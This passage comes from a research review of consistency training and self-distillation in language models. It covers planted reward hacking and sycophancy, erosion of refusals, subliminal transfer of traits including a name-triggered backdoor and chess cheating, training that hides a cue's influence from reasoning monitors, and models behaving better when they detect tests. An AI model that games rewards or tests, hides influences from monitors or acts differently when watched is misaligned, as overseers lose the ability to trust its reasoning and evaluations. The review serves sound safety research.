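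To see whether selecting answers by score explained their results, Africa and Mani sorted candidate answers into ten groups by score and measured the fault rate in each. For diverse decoding on a reward-hacking model with 70 billion weights, the rate ranged only from 47% to 56%, so choosing even the best-scoring tenth could change it by only a few points. The rate varied similarly little across groups in most other cases, but many of the changes after training were much larger.

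They also varied the number of candidates for Llama-3.1-8B with planted reward hacking. Using one candidate, which leaves nothing to select, worked about as well as using any larger number, and often better.

| Change in reward hacking (points) | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |
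| Self-rewarding | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |

The researchers conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the distribution of labels, the targets that the methods produce. The shift is KL(Q ‖ P), averaged over prompts, where P is the model's ordinary distribution over answers and Q is the distribution of the targets. A rewritten draft or an answer with a score in front differs from what the model would ordinarily write, even if nobody chose it from several candidates, and fine-tuning on such text can disturb a planted habit.

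This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. With one candidate, self-confidence changes the model's distribution only by sampling at a lower temperature and leaving out unlikely tokens. Fine-tuning on such samples still cut reward hacking by 17 points, and it is unclear why such a small change would have such a large effect. The table is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which diverse decoding with three candidates cut reward hacking on the same model by 61.3 points. The table shows increases with two and four candidates. Either the procedures differed or the results are very noisy.

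### Training without selection

Greedy self-training is a better test of the explanation. The model writes one answer to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and the researchers fine-tune it on those answers without scoring or filtering them. They did this with four models and five seeds per fault.

| Average change (points) | Greedy self-training | Best of several answers, chosen by an external reward model |
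|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | +1.7 |

In the main experiment, greedy self-training reduced reward hacking more than self-confidence, multi-view consistency or self-rewarding. This supports the idea that fine-tuning on the model's own text is enough to weaken this fault. Diverse decoding did better than greedy self-training by 28.9 points in matched runs, so its ranking model or its unusual ways of generating answers must also have helped.

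The control suggests that selection contributes to the rise in sycophancy. Greedy self-training left average sycophancy nearly unchanged, while four of the five label-based methods raised it. Africa and Mani caution that most of those methods sample at random, which could also explain the difference. Multi-view consistency mostly avoids this problem because its targets are also greedy answers. It differs from greedy self-training mainly in discarding prompts on which the model's answers disagree across formats. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than greedy self-training. This would be expected if the filter kept the prompts on which the model was most reliably sycophantic, but the difference is barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons.

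The problem does not depend on a model judging itself, since it also appeared when the external reward model, a separate network, chose the targets. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of those 20 runs. The average rise was just 1.5 points, so the effect was small, though consistent in direction.

Another control replaced some of the reward-hacking model's targets with answers from other models. Using the original Llama-3.1-8B for half of the targets increased the average reduction in hacking from 19.5 to 39.0 points, which makes sense because the original model didn't have the planted fault. Using the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for half shrank the reduction from 24.9 to 2.4 points. The researchers suggest that the larger model's answers may have been too unlike the student's own. The two baseline reductions, 19.5 and 24.9 points, should describe the same condition, so differences of about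 5 points may be noise. The paper also gives a starting hacking rate of 22.78% for this experiment, which cannot be right if the rate fell by 39 points.

Instruction tuning made a larger difference. Averaged over the five label-based methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model trained mainly to predict text, and fell by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani credit reinforcement learning from human feedback with protecting the instruction-tuned model and warn that developers may apply consistency training before that stage.

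Comparing two finished models cannot show which stage of training gave the protection. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the published stages of three open model families and finds that it arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. This goes against the common view that preference training is the main cause, but it doesn't show that preference training protects a model from later damage.

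There is also reason to doubt that base models are generally vulnerable. Sycophancy rose by an average of about 4 points across the five smaller models. If the Llama comparison uses the same runs, the base Llama's rise of 19.8 points accounts for nearly all of that average, since 19.8 divided by five is 4.0, and the average change in the other four models was close to zero. Two of those four, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, are also base models. The average rise in sycophancy under the label-based methods may therefore be largely due to one model.

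### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani explain the contrast between reward hacking and sycophancy by how well each fault survives a change in the prompt or sampling method. A brittle fault appears only in some circumstances, so training the model to behave consistently tends to remove it. A stable fault appears however the developer prompts the model, so the training targets contain it and training reinforces it. Reward hacking is more brittle because the model has to find a particular trick, while a sycophantic model can use the same strategy of agreeing with the user everywhere.

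They support this by comparing the targets that an 8-billion-weight and a 70-billion-weight model produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' targets was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward-hacking answers varied widely and included repeating a question to inflate a count and guessing the test cases.

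Frequency alone would not have predicted the contrast, because both faults started at about 77%. But the hypothesis is about how much one model's behavior varies as its prompt changes, and this comparison measures variation between two models. The difference in variation may also reflect the tests. The sycophancy prompts were all about greatest common divisors, so answers to them would vary less in any case than answers to the reward-hacking tasks, which came from six categories. A more direct test would measure how often each fault persists after a particular change of prompt, then check whether that predicts the effect of training.

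A fault's stability may depend on the model. At 70 billion weights, the label-based methods raised reward hacking by an average of 23.0 points, and it did not fall in any of the ten runs. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points, and spurious correlations fell in nine. The researchers suspect that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. However, each combination of model, fault and method had only one run at this size. Stability also needs to be measured separately, because otherwise a fault can simply be called brittle when it falls and stable when it rises.

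### Harmful compliance after training

Consistency training also increased harmful compliance, which nobody had deliberately planted. Africa and Mani tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests on which a judge scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 after planting to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

One passage in the paper's appendix has the scale backwards and describes the rise in harmful compliance as a recovery of safety. Runs in which the planted fault fell further tended to show a larger rise in harmful compliance, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.229). This is worrying because a developer who tested only for the planted fault could see an improvement and miss this increase. Part of the increase may reflect recovered ability, because a model left unable to write useful answers would also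 score near zero.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found a much larger rise without planting any fault. They started with Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B, both of which initially refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests. The teacher prompt added a short cue such as "Excellent", and the student learned to match the teacher without it. After each update, the student became the next teacher.

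The researchers measured the effect on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe requests. When the cue was "Excellent" and the models were trained on the teacher's responses, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen and from 26% to 94% for Phi. Training on the student's responses raised it to between 47% and 57%. Training on harmless requests selected for their predicted effect on safety also caused the problem, but training on a random set of harmless requests did not, and neither did the cue "Do not help with my request".

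The cue did not make the original models more compliant, so the first teacher had no such fault to pass on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, where a refusal usually begins, and that repeated training magnified the change. The effect grew with model size. For Qwen3-32B, scores rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT.

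These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the checkpoint that complied with harmful requests most often on a validation set, after excluding checkpoints that produced too much nonsense. They also trained over many rounds with a teacher that changed along the way, while Africa and Mani generated their labels once. Still, the result shows that refusals in the initial targets do not guarantee a safe model after many rounds.

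### Why earlier studies found less sycophancy

Earlier studies by Chua and colleagues and by Irpan and colleagues had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. The earlier studies used ordinary assistants, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound, so training them to give the same answers to wrapped prompts improved them. Africa and Mani say that the organisms with planted sycophancy were often sycophantic even on clean prompts.

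The same Llama model has given different results with and without a planted fault. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied BCT to ordinary versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, which Africa and Mani also used. The training made both models less likely to follow the kind of misleading cue it included. It also made Llama less likely to follow other kinds of cue, but on average it did not do so for gpt-oss.

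A planted fault is not an obstacle to the training if the clean answers are free of it, and after inoculation the clean answers to the test questions almost always were. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah describe BCT as a method that takes few resources and reduces the misalignment that remains in such models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* therefore concludes that consistency helps only when the target matches the structure of the failure.

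The explanation also fits planted emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani planted it with requests in which the user welcomes risk, then used requests without that remark as the clean prompts. The clean answers may have been safer, and BCT and ACT both reduced the fault. The explanation fits sycophancy less well. In the published example, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with, so an answer may be wrong but could hardly be sycophantic. Training the model to match that answer should have reduced agreement with the user, unless the training failed to transfer the answer or damaged the model's arithmetic.

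Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) wrote the closest follow-up, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, but did not repeat the planted-fault experiment. They compared ACT, BCT and two related methods on ordinary versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,213 training questions. Every method made both models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, so ACT does not increase sycophancy in general.

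But correct suggestions lost influence too. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a wrong suggestion spoiled an answer the model would otherwise get right, and how often a correct suggestion rescued one it would otherwise get wrong. For all four methods on Gemma, the rescue rate fell by 1.10 to 1.32 times as many percentage points as the spoiling rate. The researchers then used an answer key to improve BCT's training targets, keeping right answers, fixing wrong ones when the suggestion was correct, and discarding the rest. This mostly weakened both effects, so the better targets did not teach the models when to trust a suggestion.

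The control also indicates that self-training can worsen sycophancy. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without any suggestion in the prompt made Llama more likely to follow suggestions, but on Gemma it achieved two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue.

### How far the results apply

Researchers can measure changes in planted faults precisely, but these faults may not behave like those that arise in ordinary training. A habit learned from about 20 arithmetic problems could be much narrower than sycophancy learned from a huge body of text and years of user feedback. Africa and Mani acknowledge this, and note that many of their measurements rely on language models as judges. For emergent misalignment, they tried five cutoffs for what counts as a misaligned answer. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of the 75 re-scored runs at every cutoff, so the choice of cutoff matters little,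 but the judge could still be biased.

They did not test scheming, in which a model hides its real goals while pursuing them. They expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed, and they hypothesize that consistency training could strengthen faults of this type.

Africa and Mani recommend that developers reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, not assume that more candidates make selection safer, and test for harmful behavior afterward, especially when they change the model's size. The last recommendation has the strongest support because it holds even if Africa and Mani's account of brittle and stable faults is wrong.

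## Traits that pass through data that looks clean

A model can inherit faults even if a developer reads the self-targets and discards the bad ones before training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model with an unusual preference can pass it on through data that contain no mention of it, an effect they named subliminal learning.

### Animal preferences in number sequences

The standard experiment has five steps.

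1. The developer gives a model a system prompt such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. With this prompt in place, the model continues thousands of lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
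5. The developer asks the trained model for its favorite animal.

The trained model often names the teacher's preferred animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With Qwen's usual system prompt, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues also transferred preferences through code, and misaligned behavior through written reasoning.

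*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) points out that this is a special case of context distillation. The teacher prompt is the system prompt plus a request for numbers, and the student prompt is the request alone. It is unusual only in that the requests are unrelated to the system prompt.

They also show that the lists contain information about the prompt. Let s\* be the system prompt that produced the data, and suppose someone tries to predict the same data with the original weights and some other system prompt s. The average loss is then

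H + KL( p₀(y | x, s\*) ‖ p₀(y | x, s) )

where H is the entropy of the teacher's answers and does not depend on s. The KL term is zero when s = s\*, so no other prompt predicts the data better. Across four animals, the average loss was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's default one. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, so in practice the lists identify the prompt only approximately.

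In small models, much of the signal lies in which numbers appear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to write first. This destroyed any pattern in the order, yet the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. Someone reading the lists one at a time would be unlikely to notice the skew toward certain numbers or connect it with an animal.

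### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved a result that helps explain why, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a simple version of the argument.

Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output on the training data responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

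Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds whatever the data are about.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a trait can pass from a teacher to a student through unrelated data. The model's output is a + b on number questions and a on owl questions. Teacher and student both start with a = b = 0, and training on owls then raises the teacher's a to 1. When the student is trained to match the teacher's number output, both of its weights move equally and stop at 0.5, so its owl output rises halfway to the teacher's. If the number output depended only on b, the same data would leave the student's owl output at 0.

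The proof covers only a single small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so the proof applies to context distillation only to the extent that the prompt acts like a small change in the weights.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the first limit with small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10%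 for guessing.

The student's updates pointed only very slightly toward better digit reading (average cosine similarity 0.0075), but they did so on 78% of steps. This weak alignment caused the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

Even when the student and teacher share a starting point, the training outputs must also reflect the relevant change. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained the student to match only the teacher's digit outputs. A narrow network picked up about 40% of the teacher's confusion, while two convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none.

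Traits usually don't pass between language models built on different base models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and fine-tuned a Nemotron model on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. Nemotron's counting accuracy stayed at about 9%, though direct training raised it to 81%. But Hu and colleagues report that Draganov and colleagues found traits can pass between such models when the requests cover a broad range of subjects.

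### One direction, or an artifact of low-rank training?

Two papers from 2026 explain the mechanism in ways that seem to conflict. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue that the prompt acts mostly like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. They estimated this vector by averaging the difference between the activations with the animal prompt and those with a neutral one.

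When they removed the vector from the prompted teacher's activations, its number lists transferred almost none of the preference, while adding the vector to an unprompted model made that model's lists transfer it. Training had also given the student a closely aligned vector of its own, and undoing that change removed more than half of the student's preference. A single direction therefore explains most, but not all, of the effect.

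This account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more strongly an animal's vector changed the original model's stated favorite, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer (correlation 0.75). Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the favorite, and those preferences did not transfer.

Nief and colleagues instead attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. The trained model's preference for wolves was 1% at rank 2, peaked at 50% at rank 32, and fell to 10% at rank 512. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, while dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained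 all the weights.

The results are more compatible than the titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights of three models. Nief and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the correction alone reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64. The papers disagree mainly about how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues found that students learn even meaningless random vectors from a teacher's output, and that this sometimes happens, more weakly, when all the weights are trained.

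The effect is probably not just a LoRA artifact, since the digit networks had no low-rank corrections. Hu and colleagues also strengthened the effect in language models by training only the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into numbers, and this worked even in models that had shown no transfer with the usual method. The effect seems to depend on which weights the training can change. Still, if transfer also fails under full training in larger models and for other traits, that would be good news for developers who train all the weights.

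The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects whether traits transfer. Blank and colleagues got no transfer from plain gradient descent, even when it fitted the number lists about as well as Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They mention another group that did get transfer with it after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result. Their failure to get transfer is hard to reconcile with the theory, since the one-step proof is about plain gradient descent.

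### A fragile effect

Transfer also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on wolf data with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time. The rate was 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with one that identified the model as ChatGPT. The 19.9% may reflect little transfer, because students trained with any other prompt scored between 15% and 20% at every rank when tested with the ChatGPT prompt.

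The effect was much stronger when training and testing both used the ChatGPT prompt, with students naming wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. The same students named wolves in at most 1% of answers when tested with Qwen's prompt. In students trained with Qwen's prompt, Nief and colleagues applied the low-rank correction only at the word "Qwen", and this recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The model had learned the preference as a response to text that appeared in every training example. A test with a different system prompt could therefore miss a trait that reappears in use, as with conditional misalignment after inoculation.

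Africa and Mani planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth planted fault in their study of consistency training, but dropped it because it was too unreliable. Fewer than 20% of 25 attempts, across five models, raised the preference by more than 5 points. This may be little evidence about the original effect, because their appendix describes training examples that ask for a favorite animal and give the answer "owl", whereas the data in the original design never mention the animal.

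Data can carry a trait even when a student trained on them does not pick it up. Hu and colleagues recovered a prompt naming the teacher's animal from some datasets that had not changed the student's preference. A different training method might transfer the trait from the same data.

### Transfer to related traits

The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favorite city, animal or color and measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, a closely related answer did. These gains are relative to the original model, so the answer that gained most was not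 necessarily the student's new favorite.

A student model can pick up the subject of its teacher's trait without picking up the teacher's attitude toward it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as more similar to the teacher's trait. For owls and the color crimson, this shift was about as large when the teacher hated the subject as when it loved it. The students' stated preferences did depend on the teacher's attitude: they named crimson as their favorite 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%. A developer who tests only for the exact trait in the teacher prompt could miss side effects like the shift in image representations.

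### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A love of owls is harmless, but more serious traits may also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues cite studies in which sycophancy and malicious personas transferred, and Hu and colleagues mention changed attitudes toward political figures. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that are harder to describe in a prompt.

| What the teacher had learned | Student's training data | Original model | Student | Teacher |
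|---|---|---|---|---|
| To count letters (% correct) | Answers to general requests | 27.3 | 59.8 | 95.2 |
| To predict the outputs of a random neural network (share of variance explained) | Word lists and general answers | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| To answer in French if the prompt contains a female name (% in French) | Number lists | – | 23.5 | 95.5 |
| To cheat in a chess game it cannot otherwise win (% of games) | Number lists | 10.9 | 58.3 | Nearly 100 |

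The French example is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name, so they had learned the condition as well as the behavior. In the chess experiment, students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers, or from teachers with random steering vectors, cheated in at most 7.3% of games. Training on numbers alone was therefore not enough to cause cheating.

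The single-direction account explains these traits less completely. A steering vector optimized for the random-network task did as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. When the researchers shifted each input by half a unit, the vector's score fell from 0.39 to 0.11, while the student's fell from 0.38 to 0.29.

Except for letter counting, the results in the table come from training on the teacher's probabilities for each token. Only the random-network task proved to need these probabilities. When trained on sampled text, the student learned that task's answer format but none of the mapping. The French backdoor transferred through sampled text, but only with 50 times as much data, and it reached at most 17%. Letter counting transferred through just 11,000 sampled answers, perhaps because the model already had some of the skill.

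Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof. They did not test scheming or secret loyalties, and their data were much narrower than the data a company would use. They suggest that larger and more varied data could make the transfer stronger, but this is untested. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that researchers still need to find out whether traits survive several rounds of distillation.

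### What clean targets can establish

Self-distillation always meets the shared-base condition, because the same model produces the targets and learns from them. Reading or filtering the targets can reveal an unwanted trait, but the trait may still pass to the trained model even when the targets look clean.

The risk depends on where the trait comes from. If the teacher prompt causes it, training can put it into the weights along with the behavior the developer wanted. This risk is highest in context distillation, particularly when a long prompt has side effects nobody has noticed. It is lower in consistency training with a clean teacher prompt, because everything in that prompt is also in the student prompt. If the trait is already in the weights, the student has it from the start, and removing visible examples from the data may not remove it.

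On-policy self-distillation makes filtering harder still, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities, which a text filter doesn't examine. Probabilities are also the kind of signal that worked best in *Beyond Owls*. However, all the language-model students described here learned from text the teacher wrote, so whether subliminal learning occurs in on-policy training remains an open question.

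In the closest evidence from self-distillation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that specially selected harmless requests eroded refusals, while random ones did not. Such transfer may therefore be uncommon with ordinary data, but harmless content does not rule it out.

### Defenses

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers know relatively little about how to prevent the effect. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) review the main proposals in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. These include skipping training on tokens where teachers with different traits would make different choices, removing the trait's steering vector, and inoculation prompting. A developer has to know the trait to use any of these, and could then also test for it directly, so traits that nobody suspects are the harder problem.

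Egan and colleagues say all existing defenses share this limitation, but liminal training appears to be an exception. It keeps the student's predictions close to the original model's early in training, then gradually relaxes the constraint. Its inventors reported that it suppressed traits in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit networks, however, it reduced the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because the student caught up as the constraint relaxed. In self-distillation, the constraint would also slow the learning the developer wants.

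Using a teacher built on a different base model usually prevents traits from transferring, but the model is then no longer training on its own outputs. Egan and colleagues propose keeping the shared base model and searching for the unknown trait by comparing the weight changes that several datasets produce.

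## When training removes the mention of a cue but not its influence

A model can also learn from what its training data omit. In BCT, the model writes its target response to a prompt without the cue, so the target never mentions the cue. Fine-tuning on that target makes other responses to the prompt with the cue less likely, including those that say "the user seems to favor A." If the cue still changes some answers after training, the model's reasoning for those answers will less often reveal the cue's influence. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation.

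Developers and automated monitors read a model's written reasoning partly to catch such influences. A reader knows to check the answer if the reasoning gives the user's preference as the reason for choosing A, but has no such warning if it contains only a tidy argument for A. In principle, ACT and on-policy consistency training create the same pressure to stop mentioning the cue, because they also train the model toward what it computes or predicts without the cue.

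### Fewer influenced answers, fewer mentions

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how BCT affected both the influence of cues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and how often the model mentioned them. They trained the model on two cues and tested it on five others, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors a wrong answer. They counted a cue as mentioned only if the reasoning treated it as a significant reason for the answer.

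Before training, the cues influenced 10% of answers, and the model mentioned the cue in 8% of those. In 1,000 answers, that is 100 influenced answers, 92 of which don't mention the cue. After BCT, the cues influenced 2.5% of answers and the model mentioned them in 4% of those, which leaves 24 influenced answers in 1,000 that don't mention the cue. So BCT halved the rate of mentions, but it also reduced the number of these unacknowledged cases by about three quarters.

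That advantage disappeared when the researchers went on to train the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing the wrong answers the cues pointed to. The model learned to follow the cues nearly every time, regardless of its earlier training.

| Training before the flawed reward | Mentions, before → after (% of influenced answers) | Silent influence, before → after (% of all answers) |
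|---|---|---|
| None | 8 → 11 | 9 → 88 |
| BCT | 4 → 1 | 2.5 → 99 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43 → 94 | 6 → 6 |

In verbalization fine-tuning, another model edits the reasoning from the clean prompt so that it follows the cue and names the cue as the reason, and the student trains on the edited text. This slightly increases the cue's influence but makes much more of it visible. After BCT and then reinforcement learning with the flawed reward, the model never mentioned three of the cues, so a monitor would have found no examples to investigate for those cues. The experiment is deliberately harsh, since 90% of the reinforcement learning examples rewarded following a cue. It shows that BCT can leave a cue's influence hidden if later training brings that influence back, but it doesn't measure how often later training does so.

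### Rate matching, step by step

Imran and colleagues wanted to reduce a cue's influence without training the model to stop mentioning it. Their method, rate matching consistency training, compares how often a behavior occurs on the two prompts and ignores the rest of the text. For a question with a suggested answer, it works as follows.

1. The model writes 128 responses to the wrapped prompt and 128 to the clean prompt.
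2. A program checks whether each response ends in the suggested answer and computes the rate on each prompt.
3. Each response to the wrapped prompt receives the reward −(p − r)(T − p). Here p is the rate on the wrapped prompt, r is the rate on the clean prompt, and T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Reinforcement learning (GRPO) makes responses with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

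Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 60% of the time on the wrapped prompt and 20% on the clean one. A response that gives it earns −0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.16, and any other response earns −0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.24. Training therefore pushes the 60% down. At 20% all the rewards are zero. If the rate overshot to 10%, the signs would reverse, with +0.09 for the suggested answer and −0.01 for the others. A model therefore gains nothing by learning to contradict the user, which is a possible shortcut under BCT when the suggestions in the data are always wrong. (GRPO usually rescales the rewards for each question, which keeps their signs and proportions but not the size of the gap.)

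A response that discusses the suggestion and rejects it gets the same +0.24 as one that never mentions it, whereas BCT would penalize the discussion.

Rate matching can still discourage mentions indirectly if they tend to occur in the responses that follow the cue. In the example, suppose 90% of the responses giving the suggested answer mention the suggestion, and only 10% of the others do. Responses that mention it then earn −0.13 on average, and responses without a mention earn +0.18. If mentions were equally common in both groups, both averages would be zero. Imran and colleagues also cite Drori and colleagues, who found that rewarding only a model's output can still change its reasoning.

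The method also inherits the model's own errors. If the model gives the suggested wrong answer 20% of the time on the clean prompt, the target is also 20%. But the method takes only this rate from the clean prompt for each question, whereas BCT takes the full text of the response.

Rate matching could work even for a cue that no prompt can omit, such as the order of two texts, because the reference doesn't have to be a clean prompt. A developer could show the texts in both orders, measure how often the model prefers one author's text in each order, and train the model to bring both rates toward their average, which would be 50% if the rates were 70% and 30%.

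### Results on six cues

Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. The training cue was an argument for a wrong answer, presented as someone else's writing. The test used that cue and five others from Chua and colleagues' set, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are much harder than the training questions.

The study used two main measures. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the suggested answer with the cue but not without it. The verbalization rate is the share of those switched answers containing any text that would make no sense without the cue.

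| Change from the original model | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, trained cue | Fell in both models | Fell in both, but less than with BCT |
| Switch rate, average of five other cues | Fell in Llama, no significant change in gpt-oss | Fell in both |
| Verbalization rate, trained cue | Fell substantially in both | Fell in gpt-oss, no significant change in Llama |
| Verbalization rate, average of five other cues | Fell substantially in both | Rose in gpt-oss, no significant change in Llama |

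BCT's weak result on gpt-oss came mainly from one cue, the only one in the test that involved more than one turn of conversation. In this cue, the prompt puts a wrong answer in the model's earlier turn and asks the model to explain its reasoning. BCT made the model significantly more likely to keep that answer.

The drop in mentions comes from the changed prompt, not from fine-tuning in general. When BCT used clean prompts both to generate responses and to train on them, the verbalization rate stayed close to the original. In another experiment, which trained on two cues, BCT again greatly reduced mentions, while rate matching reduced them much less.

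The model answered each prompt only once, so some of the switches these measures count happened by chance. A model unaffected by the cue that gives the suggested answer 15% of the time on either prompt would still appear to switch toward it on 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13%, of questions. This could exaggerate obfuscation. If BCT removed most of the cue's real influence, most of the remaining switches would be due to chance, and the model would have little reason to mention the cue in them.

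Two results count against that explanation. Luck would produce as many switches away from the suggested answer as toward it, but in both models switches away were much rarer. Rate matching also reduced Llama's switching on the five other cues about as much as BCT did, without a significant drop in mentions. So the evidence for obfuscation is good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

The researchers acknowledge that their verbalization measure is also lenient. It counts even indirect references to the cue, such as a remark that the other person's argument is weak, from which a monitor could not tell that the cue had changed the answer. The rate probably overstates how many cases a monitor would catch, so BCT may remove fewer useful warnings than the drop suggests. Turpin and colleagues' stricter definition gave much lower rates, but BCT reduced those too.

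Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It had a significant effect after training on 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. But those 64 questions required 64 × 2 × 128 = 16,384 sampled responses, four times the 4,096 examples in the BCT run. Neither method significantly changed accuracy on clean prompts, though it was only 11% to 13% before training. The researchers tested two small models on multiple-choice questions, where a program can easily recognize the behavior. A judge would have to recognize flattery in open-ended advice, and its mistakes would affect the reward.

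### When the cue is that the model is being tested

Imran and colleagues developed rate matching for a different problem. Some models behave better when they recognize a safety test, which makes the test a poor guide to how they behave in use. In an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehavior became more common when they removed passages about being tested and rarer when they inserted them. OpenAI found that, in o3 and newer models, reasoning about grading and oversight increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

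A model's written remarks about being tested are one of the main warning signs of this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

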